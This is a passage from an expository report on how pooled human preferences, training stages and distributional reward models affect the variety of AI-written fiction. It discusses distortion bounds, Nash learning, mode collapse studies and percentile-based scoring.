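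Matching also keeps any flaws in the pooled scores. It reproduces the readers' overall choices, including their mistakes, and cannot direct P to the people who like it.

### How far average value can fall

In the P and S example, pooling reduces the average rating only slightly, because the two mean ratings are close. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) asked how large this loss could get. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average value divided by the average value of the policy the method produces, in the worst-case population. A distortion of 2 means the policy may deliver only half of the best achievable average value.

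The analysis assumes that every reader assigns each output a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. It considers one prompt at a time and lets the number of comparisons grow without limit. The benchmark is a single policy for the whole population, so the calculation leaves out the gain from giving different readers different outputs.

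The bounds depend on one quantity:

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When each reader contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D. The proof constructs a population whose values can't be inferred from its votes. At β = 4.6, for example, a reader picks a worthless output over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose 1% of readers value one strange story at 1 and all other stories at 0, while the remaining 99% value the strange story at 0 and each of the others at about 0.004. The 1% almost always pick the strange story when it is offered, and the rest choose almost at random with a slight preference against it, so every pair of stories splits 50–50. The votes therefore can't distinguish the strange story from the others, even though it has 2.34 times the average value of any other.

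For a pooled reward model with no KL constraint, Gölz and colleagues prove that distortion is at most D², or about 5.5 at β = 4.6. For high β, it can reach at least roughly β. These limits don't predict the distortion a developer will see in a particular case, and P and S fall far below them. Ratings out of ten with β = 1 per point correspond to β = 10 on the scale from 0 to 1, so D is 5 and D² is 25, but the actual ratio for P and S is 5.2/5, or 1.04.

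Limiting how far the policy can move makes the worst case much worse, because distortion then grows exponentially in β. In the construction behind this result, raters nearly always compare one of two kinds of story, A or B, with a third kind, C, which is excellent but which the starting model almost never writes. Nearly all readers value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but two in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. At β = 10, B beats C in about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, and A beats C in about 2.2. If direct comparisons between A and B are rare enough, the pooled model scores B above A. The constraint prevents the policy from moving to C, so tuning moves the output towards B, whose average value is one five-hundredth of A's.

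This time the pooled model wrongly favours the niche work, so pooling does not always produce blandness. The numbers are artificial. With a realistic number of comparisons, chance would decide whether A or B came out ahead, since neither wins often enough against C to measure the difference.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential growth comes from a mismatch in the data rather than from pooling itself. (Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) Gölz and colleagues let the mix of outputs that raters compare differ without limit from the mix that the starting model writes, and they explicitly left open the case where the two match. Oko and colleagues measure the mismatch by B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities in the two mixes. They also clip the rewards to cap extreme scores. In what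 they describe as a representative regime, distortion then grows in proportion to β · B, apart from logarithmic factors. Without any mismatch, it grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes in its plain-language summary that the loss stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Both papers use individual Bradley-Terry choices and judge a policy by its average value, so they do not contradict each other. A developer who collects comparisons between the starting model's own outputs avoids an extreme mismatch. One who fits a reward model to human-written forum stories, as Fein and colleagues did, and then tunes a language model with it may face one, because the language model may rarely write the kinds of story that dominate the comparisons.

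These results are in tension with the advice to show raters deliberately varied outputs, because if raters see a kind of story 100 times as often as the model writes it, B is at least ln 100, or about 4.6. Under these results, the safest approach would be to use the varied pairs to learn about tastes, and to weight the comparisons towards the model's usual output when fitting the pooled score.

### Nash learning

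Instead of giving each output a score, developers can keep the comparisons as comparisons. In Nash learning, which Munos and colleagues developed mainly at Google DeepMind, a preference model takes in two outputs and predicts the chance that a randomly chosen reader prefers the first. Training then looks for the policy whose outputs do best against the toughest competing policy:

choose q to maximise the minimum over q′ of P(q beats q′)

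In this game, two players each choose a policy, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. No competing policy wins more than half of its comparisons against the equilibrium policy. An ideally fitted preference model does not depend on which pairs the raters saw, because the share of readers who prefer P to S is the same whatever else is in the pool.

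Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference with three outputs and three equally common types of reader. Each type has a preference within only one pair of outputs and chooses at random within the other two pairs. The first type prefers output 2 to output 1, the second prefers 1 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 2. Overall, 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2, each by two to one. The population's preferences are therefore circular, although no individual reader's are. If the first type becomes slightly rarer than the other two, a pooled model gives output 1 the highest score, and a policy that maximises the score produces only that output. If the first type becomes slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to output 2. In both cases, the Nash policy still produces each output about a third of the time.

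With only P and S, there is no such cycle. S wins 57.4% of comparisons at β = 1, so without a KL penalty the Nash policy always writes S. Nash learning preserves variety when majority preferences form a cycle, but it does not specifically protect an output that 40% of readers love and a majority rejects.

The Nash policy offers a better guarantee for average value. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is exactly D, the lowest possible, for any starting model and any limit on how far the policy can move from it. At β = 4.6, it delivers at least 1/2.34, or 43%, of the best achievable average value. The guarantee holds because the equilibrium policy must, on average, win at least half of its comparisons against every permitted competitor, including the policy with the highest average value. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that the guarantee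 covers the population as a whole but doesn't extend to groups within it.

In training, the generator writes one output and an opponent writes another, and the preference model's prediction serves as the reward. In the version that worked best for Munos and colleagues, the opponent was a blend of the current policy and the starting model. They tested the method on summaries of online posts, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. It preferred one Nash-trained model's summaries to those of a standard RLHF model 59.8% of the time. They caution that the two methods relied on different learned models and that the experiment was not meant to establish which is better. A single machine's judgments of summaries are also weak evidence about readers who disagree over fiction.

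### Divided opinion and sales

The calculations so far assume that a generator gives a polarizing work to every reader. When readers choose for themselves, as in a bookshop, a work that divides opinion can do well. Monic Sun (2012) studied this in *How Does the Variance of Product Ratings Matter?*, using a theoretical model and data on books from Amazon's and Barnes & Noble's online shops.

Sun argues that a low average rating may mean that a book is bad or that it suits only some readers. If the ratings are also widely spread, the second explanation becomes more likely, and a buyer who shares the tastes of those who liked the book has a reason to buy it. When the average is high, a wide spread is only a sign that some buyers were disappointed. She therefore predicted that a wider spread would help sales only when the average was low. In her data, a larger standard deviation of Amazon ratings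 went with a better relative sales rank for books averaging below 4.1 stars, which made up 35% of the sample.

The finding supports the view that P's 40% are a real audience rather than noise around a mediocre mean. But sales depend on people finding the book and recognising that it is for them, while someone who asks a generator for a story usually gets whatever the policy produces. People who rate books have also mostly chosen to read them, so ratings may vary less among buyers than among readers at large. Sun's result supports letting readers choose, but it gives little reason to write P instead of S for a random reader.

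### When pooling is the right choice

A single pooled score works well when readers mostly agree, or when their disagreements scatter in the same way around every output. Readers probably come close to agreeing about typos, broken plots and characters who change names halfway through a story, because few readers want them. A developer can pool all the judgments of these faults and benefit from the larger sample. Pooling works less well for an unconventional ending, which changes the spread of opinion as well as the average.

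Pooling is also reasonable when one output, such as the text of a public exhibition, has to serve everyone and the developer wants broad appeal. S is then the sensible answer, but the developer should still check that it wins because readers find it broadly acceptable, and not because the pool happened to contain weak alternatives or several copies of the same one.

A further condition is that the purpose stays fixed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that building one reward into a generator improves its expected performance when the reward matches a stable goal. When the goal may vary, the same training improves performance on one objective but reduces flexibility on others. If a model is tuned until only 4.8% of its output resembles P, a program or reader selecting from that output later will find very little like P. For a product with many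 kinds of users, a moderate λ keeps such selection possible even if the developer has no better reward model yet.

Lack of data can also justify pooling, at least for a while. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which studies DPO-style methods, finds that even minimal information about users improves results substantially. It also finds that the best policy can be learned with full feedback from every type of user, but that no direct loss can do this while using data efficiently. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to identify how common each type of reader is. This result is more encouraging for anyone who can still change how the judgments are collected.

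## How much of the blandness comes from pooling

A pooled reward model can stop a generator from producing strange stories, but other parts of training can do the same, and a reader can't tell the results apart. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a language model for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", and three attempts all opened with a woman named Elara who had vanished and left her side of the bed cold. Researchers call this narrowing mode collapse.

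The blandness could have at least four causes. Raters may share a liking for familiar text, in which case even a model tuned for one of them would write conventionally. Pooling may discard the tastes of minority readers, such as the admirers of story P. Optimization may concentrate the model's outputs on whatever scores highest, no matter who supplied the judgments. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model to imitate example answers, may have narrowed the model's writing before preference tuning began if the examples were narrow.

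### What would tell the causes apart

Each cause should leave a different trace:

| Cause | What a developer should see |
|---|---|
| Shared liking for familiar text | Nearly every rater, taken separately, picks the more predictable of two equally good texts |
| Pooling | Raters' favourites differ, and reward models fitted to separate groups put different works on top |
| Optimization | Output narrows as λ falls, even when every judgment comes from one reader |
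| Supervised fine-tuning | Output is already narrow before preference tuning, and less so after training on more varied examples |

The most direct test of pooling would start from a single fine-tuned model and a set of comparisons that records who made each one. A developer would tune one copy of the model on everyone's comparisons and one on each group's, keeping λ and the number of comparisons the same. Pooling would be the cause of the blandness if the groups' models wrote different kinds of story and the pooled model wrote only the majority's kind, but not if every group's model wrote about Elara.

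The studies below compare stages of training or finished models. None of them varies whose judgments go into the reward, so they give only indirect evidence about pooling.

### A liking for familiar text

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and things that are easy to take in. Zhang and colleagues therefore expected raters to favour conventional text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a text is by its log-probability under a pretrained model and, leaving aside noise, write the reward as

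r(y) = v(y) + α · log p(y)

where v(y) is the text's real value for the task and α is the weight of familiarity. To estimate α they used HelpSteer, a public dataset that contains separate ratings of chatbot answers for correctness and for helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. Among these, the more typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did, each give or take 0.07.

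Substituting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/λ) · exp(v(y)/λ)

Any positive α makes the exponent on p(y) larger than one, so common outputs become more common at the expense of rare ones that are just as good. If a model writes a conventional ending 90% of the time and an equally good strange one 10% of the time, an exponent of 1.5 reduces the strange ending to 3.6% and an exponent of 2 reduces it to 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues fitted their estimate of 0.57 to the log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. The estimate therefore can't be used directly in this exponent, and their analysis supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

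Zhang and colleagues argue that the narrowing would persist even with a perfect reward model, because the judgments themselves are biased. That follows if all readers share the bias, but α is an average over raters. It would be about 0.57 if every rater had that much liking for familiar text, and also if 80% of raters had an α of 0.9 while the other 20% preferred less predictable answers and had an α of −0.75. In the second case, pooling would be part of the cause, because the average would hide the minority's taste. Fitting α separately for each rater would show which case holds. The MFA-trained experts described earlier avoided machine-like excerpts that lay readers chose as readily as any others, which is some reason to expect a split.

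HelpSteer also isn't a creative writing dataset, and a person who wants help with a spreadsheet has good reason to prefer a predictable answer. When two answers are equally correct, the clearer one may well be more predictable, so some of the apparent bias could be a sound judgment of quality.

### What each stage of training removes

Some developers publish a version of their model from each stage of training, so outsiders can measure at which stage variety disappears. Studies that do this usually start with a pretrained base model, then follow it through SFT, DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with machine-checkable answers, such as mathematics.

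Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, continue poems. They scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, out of a maximum of 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, the version after SFT 20.8% and the version after DPO 10.8%.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examined 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, using 16 generated answers to each prompt. In the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of the Think line, the model imitated about 2.3 million worked-out answers from two other models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and trained on about 2.2 million more examples from a wider range of sources.

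In *Narrative Flattening* (2026), Li, Zhu and colleagues study only fiction. They cut 3,353 human stories at four points and had four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo write the rest, five times for each opening. Of the stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops, and 100 from StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish.

The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained after each stage.

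| Study | Model | Variety in | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Tülu 3 70B | Meaning of poem continuations | 46% | 24% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think | Meaning of answers to one prompt | 38% | 34% |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Meaning of answers to one prompt | 62% | 39% |
| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B | Style across *New Yorker* stories | 14% | 8% |
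| Li and colleagues | OLMo 32B | Style of five continuations of one opening | 83% | about 40% |

In four of the five rows, SFT removes more of the original variety than DPO does. Much of the narrowing therefore happens before the model learns from anyone's preferences, so pooling can't have caused that part. But in the last row, which is closest to what a user sees when asking for another version of the same story, most of the loss happens during DPO.

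How much each stage contributes depends on whether the loss is counted in points or as a share of the variety left before that stage. For Tülu 3, SFT removes 24.6 points and DPO only 10, but each stage removes roughly half of what it starts with. The order of the stages also matters. In Olmo 3, DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line but only 4% in the Think line, apparently because SFT had left little to remove. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the base model continued raw text while the later versions received an instruction to continue the story, so their SFT figures also include the effect of that change.

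The Instruct line gives the best evidence that the SFT examples matter. It began from a model that retained 38% of the base model's variety, and training on examples from more sources raised this to 62%. Here the same method on different data widened the output instead of narrowing it, though retraining a model that has already collapsed may have its own effects. After the final reinforcement-learning stage, however, the two lines retained similar amounts of variety, 38% for Think and 34% for Instruct.

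### Is the base model the right standard?

Li and colleagues' figures suggest that some of the base model's variety is not worth keeping, although these percentages count all of it. In their *New Yorker* test, the base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human writers' did. After SFT it varied 0.84 times as much, and after DPO 0.49 times. Compared with human fiction, then, SFT mostly removed excess variation but went slightly below the human level, and DPO caused most of the shortfall.

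The emotional content changed in a similar way. A classifier labelled about 47% of the base model's sentences as expressing conflict, compared with about 20% in the human continuations. By the end of training, conflict had fallen to 7.5%, while neutral sentences had risen to about 45%, compared with 29% in the human text. Li and colleagues reject the explanation that training simply does what a good editor would do, because the tuned model moved past the human level and changed most on *The New Yorker*, the most heavily edited of their three sources.

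Some of the variety lost in training is bad writing. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that 16 attempts at an r/WritingPrompts request amount to about 6.9 distinct stories from the base model and about 2.6 from either fully trained model. GPT-4.1-mini, used as a judge, preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers could measure how much of the lost variety was mistakes. It was over 90% on one programming test, but on a test of following formatting instructions, most of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. Stories can't be checked this way, so nobody can say what share of the 4.3 lost stories a reader would have wanted.

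The same experiment shows that tuned models can vary their wording while repeating similar content. On the story prompts, a measure of varied phrasing rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the measure of difference in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories' subjects had become alike, though their events still contradicted one another.

### Narrowing without any readers

Pooled human preferences can't have directly caused the fall in variety at Olmo 3's DPO stage, because no panel of disagreeing readers chose the preferred answers. Karouzos and colleagues report that about 200,000 of the Think line's preference pairs came from Delta Learning, a method that pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's. The Instruct line added pairs that a GPT model had judged.

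This shows that pooling isn't necessary for collapse. Optimizing against a consistent preference seems to be enough, as expected, since tuning magnifies small score gaps. Pooling may still do harm in models trained on human comparisons, and a machine judge may have learned the consensus taste from its training. But the size of a drop at the DPO stage is weak evidence of how many minority tastes a reward model has suppressed.

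Six further versions of Olmo 3 were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, on tasks other than creative writing. They kept about 93% of the base model's variety overall and nearly all of it on stories. They also wrote no better than the base model, winning about half of their comparisons with it. The result shows only that reinforcement learning can leave fiction largely unchanged when the rewards don't concern creative writing.

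According to Li and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) traced the recurring names, settings and professions in machine-written stories to preference data rather than pretraining text. That could reflect a shared liking for familiar text, a pooled majority taste, or preference pairs that came from a few models with the same habits.

Li and colleagues found that human continuations of stories from three sources differed strongly in style, by up to 0.61 on their distance measure, while the fully trained model's continuations of the same stories differed by at most 0.01. The *New Yorker* stories lost the most conflict, surprise and curiosity. The share of sentences expressing these fell from about 41% in the human text to 20% in the model's, but by only 6 or 7 points for the other two sources. The model's prose was closest to ordinary amateur fiction. A pooled reward model with mostly lay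 raters could produce this result, but so could the other three causes, and Li and colleagues say that their design can't separate them. They also tested no readers, so they don't claim that the model's stories are worse.

### Lazy poets

Poetry shows more closely what a tuned model can do but seldom does. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) had 16 open models write 1.13 million poems in 15 forms on 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. The Ministral 3 models opened 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

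Yet the models used a wide range of rhymes. Even the one with the fewest produced 9,817 different pairs of rhyming words at the ends of nearby lines. But the most common 1% of pairs made up 31% to 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with about 12% in a collection of published human poems. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the human collection has only 1,442 poems, against about 70,000 for each model, and the share of the top 1% tends to grow with the size of a collection.

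Blandness might be worse in familiar forms than in rare ones, and there is some sign that form matters. Haiku on the same subject shared the most content words, with an average overlap of 0.159, and couplets the fewest, at 0.082. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that models approach human diversity on especially rare or unusual prompts, and they advise users to make unusual requests. That advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because they don't break down their results by the rarity of the prompt or match the human poems to the machine ones by form or subject.

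The study tested only fully trained models, so it can't show which stage of training caused the repetition. "Light" was common across the models, but other frequently repeated words were specific to one model family. Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26% to 53% of its poems, depending on the model's size, while no other model used it in more than 2%. Taste shared by human readers is an unlikely explanation for a habit found in only one company's models, unless the base model already had the habit and tuning exaggerated it. Comparing the base models would show whether that happened.

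### Models that are too varied

Tuned models aren't always too narrow. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare a model with the people it should resemble by means of a ratio:

R = (chance that two of the model's answers match) / (chance that two people's answers match)

If human writers chose evenly among ten endings, two writers would pick the same one 10% of the time. Two endings from a model with R = 2 would match 20% of the time, as if the model chose evenly among only five. An R below 1 means that the model's endings are more varied than people's.

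They tested four small instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen. On questions from three large opinion surveys, three of the models were too narrow, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was close to the human level. On programming problems, where the ratio was based on how similar two programs were rather than whether they matched exactly, both Gemma models were too narrow and both Qwen models were too varied.

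The researchers then fine-tuned all four on human answers. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model came within 10% of the human level on every survey, and the ratios for code also moved towards 1 from both sides. A theorem explains why. If p is the human distribution and q the model's, then

|chance of a match under p − chance of a match under q| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

so a model that imitates a population closely enough must also reproduce its variety. Small amounts of data can do the opposite. One of the Qwen models started near the human level, and early fine-tuning on one survey pushed its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back.

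These results are evidence against the idea that SFT inherently narrows a model. They fit the Olmo 3 experiment, in which imitating two teachers narrowed the model and imitating more sources widened it. But 3,000 examples would cover much less of the range of possible stories than of the handful of possible answers to a survey question. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that covering the target population remains difficult when data are scarce.

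### Sameness across writers, and tired readers

Separate research looks at people who use AI in their own creative work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 61 effect sizes from 19 studies, found that work people made with AI was more alike from one person to the next than work made without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small difference of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. The difference was larger when the task limited the range of sensible ideas, and some of the studies suggest that it may continue after people stop using the tool.

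These studies compare people with and without AI but don't compare ways of training a model, so they can't show that pooling, or any other part of training, made the work more alike. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the researchers' comparison with fixation, a familiar effect in which seeing examples limits what people think of next. If thousands of writers start from the same model's suggestions, their work would become more alike to some extent however its developers had trained the model.

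Overexposure could lead readers to make a similar complaint. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon has argued that readers are tired of machine prose because they have seen too much of it, not because of its quality. A linguist writing in Scientific American describes realising that comparing ChatGPT's essays with essays by people meant comparing one voice with many, because each person has an idiolect, an individual way of using language. Readers come across ChatGPT's idiolect in more emails, advertisements and stories in a week than any human author's.

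There is anecdotal support for this. A passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* claims that readers can recognise the style of DeepSeek's model R1 on sight after about ten of its stories, and that asking for another brings more of the same. The second claim suggests that overexposure and mode collapse work together, since readers would tire more slowly of a model that had more than one voice.

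A developer could test the argument by giving the same machine-written stories to people who have read a lot of the model's prose and to people who have read hardly any. If the stories are simply poor, both groups should rate them low. If the problem is overexposure, only the experienced readers should, and they should also give low ratings to a human author with the same mannerisms.

The argument also shows a gap in how developers collect judgments. A rater usually sees each story only once, so a charming phrase can win every comparison and still be unbearable the hundredth time a reader sees it. A reward model that scores one output at a time cannot measure this effect, whether it represents a consensus reader or a distribution of readers. It would have to take into account what the reader has already seen.

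### Variety is not fit

A model can produce varied output without serving different readers. Suppose one generator picks at random, producing story P 40% of the time and story S 60% of the time, while another gives P to the 40% of readers who prefer it and S to the rest. Both produce the same overall mix of stories, so any measure of variety based only on the outputs scores them equally, even though only the second reliably gives readers the story they prefer.

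A model can even have the right amount of variety but the wrong mix of endings. If 90% of readers want a conventional ending and 10% want a strange one, two randomly chosen readers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If a model writes the strange ending 90% of the time, two of its outputs also agree 82% of the time. Its R would be a perfect 1, although it serves most readers badly.

Karouzos and colleagues make a similar distinction between distributional diversity, the statistical spread of a model's outputs, and representational diversity, the presence of different perspectives. They note that their measures capture only the spread. A model could score high on spread and still omit a whole point of view, or score low and still keep the differences that matter most. Ten stories about a bear, for example, may differ in setting, species and weather and still all disappoint a reader who wanted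 a funny one. To find out which differences matter in fiction, a developer would have to ask readers.

### What a different reward model could change

Pooling is the only one of the four causes that a different reward model removes directly. An invented example shows the blandness that the other causes would still produce. A base model writes a strange ending 10% of the time, and SFT lowers this to 5%. A pooled reward model then scores the strange ending half a point below the conventional one, and tuning with λ = 0.25 reduces the strange ending's frequency to 0.7%.

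| Change | Share of strange endings |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7% |
| SFT leaves the share at 10% | 1.5% |
| Reward model scores both endings equally | 5% |
| Reward model fitted to a reader who values the strange ending one point more | 74% |

A neutral score brings the output back only to the level that SFT left, which is half the base model's. A score fitted to the individual reader does far more, because it rewards the strange ending for the reader who wants it. But training can only reward endings that the model still produces. If SFT had reduced the strange ending to one story in 100,000, the same reader would still get it only 0.05% of the time, and in practice the training run might never produce one to reward. The long tail that Matthews and Hamilton found in poetry is encouraging, since it suggests that tuned models still produce many rare words and rhymes. Zhang and colleagues also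 recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety from the tuned Tülu 3 by changing only the prompt.

A liking for familiar text is a harder case because readers may really enjoy familiar stories. A developer could estimate α and subtract α · log p(y) from every score, which would bring the exponent in Zhang and colleagues' formula back to one, but if readers do enjoy those stories, this correction would override their taste. It makes more sense to estimate the liking separately for each reader or group, so that people who want familiar stories can have them without imposing them on everyone else.

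Concentration depends mainly on the optimizer. Halving all the gaps between scores has the same effect on the best policy as doubling λ, so a reward model with flatter scores acts like a stronger KL penalty. Skobelev and colleagues point out that typicality bias, the Borda count and the effects of the KL-penalized objective all persist however much preference data a developer collects, so more comparisons of the same kind won't help.

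To counter narrow SFT, Karouzos and colleagues recommend taking the examples from several models with different training instead of one or two. They expect this to slow the narrowing but not prevent it, since both of their lines finished with little more than a third of the base model's variety. They think a lasting improvement will also require changing the training objective.

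## Predicting a spread of scores instead of one score

A pooled reward model gives story P a single score, and a developer can't tell from that score that 40% of readers rate the story 10 and the rest rate it 2. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, instead gives each output a probability distribution over scores. It needs no extra data because it trains on the same anonymous comparisons as a pooled model.

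### How a model learns a spread

The predicted chance that a reader prefers output A to output B is the chance that a score drawn at random from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions of this method.

In the mean-and-variance version, the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each output, which together define a normal distribution, or bell curve. The loss for one comparison is

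loss = −log Φ((μ(chosen) − μ(rejected)) / √(s(chosen)² + s(rejected)²))

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the means stay the same, wider spreads move the prediction closer to 50%.

The categorical version fixes a row of evenly spaced values v₁, v₂, … and the network returns a probability for each. Its loss is

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(vᵢ | chosen) · p(vⱼ | rejected) · w(i, j)

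where w(i, j) is 1 if vᵢ is higher than vⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if vᵢ is lower. Suppose the model gives P a 40% chance of a 10 and a 60% chance of a 2, and puts all of S on 5. It then predicts that P beats S 40% of the time, which is correct for readers who never slip. The loss is 0.92 when a reader picks P and 0.51 when a reader picks S.

Each comparison records only a winner, but comparisons with other works in the pool can show a spread of scores. Comparing S and P alone is not enough, because a split opinion of S and a uniform opinion of P would explain a 60–40 vote equally well. P beats a work that everyone rates 3 in 40% of comparisons, and beats a work that everyone rates 9 equally often. No single score for P can produce both results, but a distribution with 40% of its weight at the top and 60% at the bottom can. S, by contrast, always beats the work rated 3 and always loses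 to the work rated 9.

The bell curve fits P badly because opinions of P form two camps with nobody in the middle. A normal distribution with P's true mean of 5.2 and standard deviation of 3.9 would beat S 52% of the time instead of 40%. To match the votes with that standard deviation, training would have to lower P's mean to about 4.0. The categorical version avoids this problem. The earlier proof that anonymous comparisons can't always rank works by their mean value applies to both versions, so a developer should trust the shape of a predicted spread more than its average.

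### How much the text explains

Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a familiar statistic, r², to summarise how far a whole dataset departs from a single shared taste:

r² = (variance of the mean scores) / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within an output's distribution)

The variance of the mean scores measures how much outputs differ from one another, and the other term measures how much opinions of the same output differ. An r² of 1 means the text accounts for all the variation in scores. The share of the variation that comes from something the model doesn't receive, such as who the reader is, is 1 − r².

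For a pool of only P and S, r² is about 0.001, because the two means are nearly equal and opinions of P vary widely. If the developer adds one story that everyone rates 1 and another that everyone rates 9, r² rises to 0.68, although readers' opinions of P and S haven't changed. A high r² can therefore result simply from including some very good and very bad writing in the pool. For creative work, it makes more sense to compute r² on stories of similar quality.

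### Experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data in which each output is a number *a* between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values the output at *a*. From 0.8 up, half the population values it at 2*a* and the other half at 0, so the average value is still *a*. The Borda count, which a pooled model follows, drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8. The pooled model's scores closely matched the Borda count, while the distributional models predicted wide spreads for the divisive outputs.

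The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. In half of the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained the reward model on both halves mixed together, without labels showing which instruction applied. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one. They also checked how often its scores matched raters' judgments of helpfulness on ordinary prompts.

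| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

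Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, and both distributional models did slightly worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one. The improvement came from ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their distributions, a pessimistic estimate that falls when opinion is divided. One prompt was a request for an article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal but also a higher variance, and its low percentile was below the refusal's. With this ranking, agreement on helpfulness was about two points lower than with the ordinary model.

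The r² values also showed the hidden conflict. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the mixture. With the categorical model, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The two models gave quite different values on the same data, so only comparisons within one model are very informative.

These experiments date from 2023 and did not test creative work. They show that a model can detect an unlabelled conflict, but the conflict was unusually clear-cut, between two written instructions that each governed half of the data. Readers' tastes in fiction probably divide in more than one way and less evenly.

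### Ordinal scores from 1 to 9

A more recent version of the categorical approach comes from a team led from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) asks a language model to mark an answer from 1 to 9 and reads off the probability the model assigns to each digit. These nine probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, are the score distribution. The model needs no new scoring layer. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the chance that the chosen answer's draw is higher, except that ties now count for nothing instead of half:

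loss = −log Σᵢ p(i | chosen) · P(rejected draws less than i)

The team also added coarse quality labels to the training data, because comparisons alone can't show whether either answer is good. An answer labelled bad should have most of its probability on scores of 1 to 3, a normal one on 4 to 6 and a good one on 7 to 9.

One test used role-play dialogue, which is closer to fiction than the helpfulness data. Six experts labelled the replies on qualities such as staying in character and moving the story forward, and the team kept a label only if at least two experts agreed. All the models below were trained on a mixture of role-play and general data. Chance performance in the last column is 25.5%.

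| Model | Picks the better of two replies | Top-scoring reply is labelled good |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by quality labels | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| Ordinal | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 75.8% | 55.8% |

The ordinal model is better than the Bradley-Terry model in each comparison with similar labels, but by only half a point to three points. The gain can't come from using the spread to choose replies, because the team ranked them by the mean. The labels also required agreement between experts, so a model does well on the test by matching a consensus.

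According to the paper, its distributions can represent disagreement between annotators, but its example only covers disagreement about how much better one answer is. One annotator rates the two answers good and normal, another rates them good and bad, and both rank the same answer first. With P and S, readers disagree about which story should rank first. The team also removed pairs whose quality labels contradicted the recorded preference, treating them as errors. This affected fewer than 0.1% of its samples, but in fiction some of those contradictions could come from two readers with different tastes.

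### Choosing by percentile

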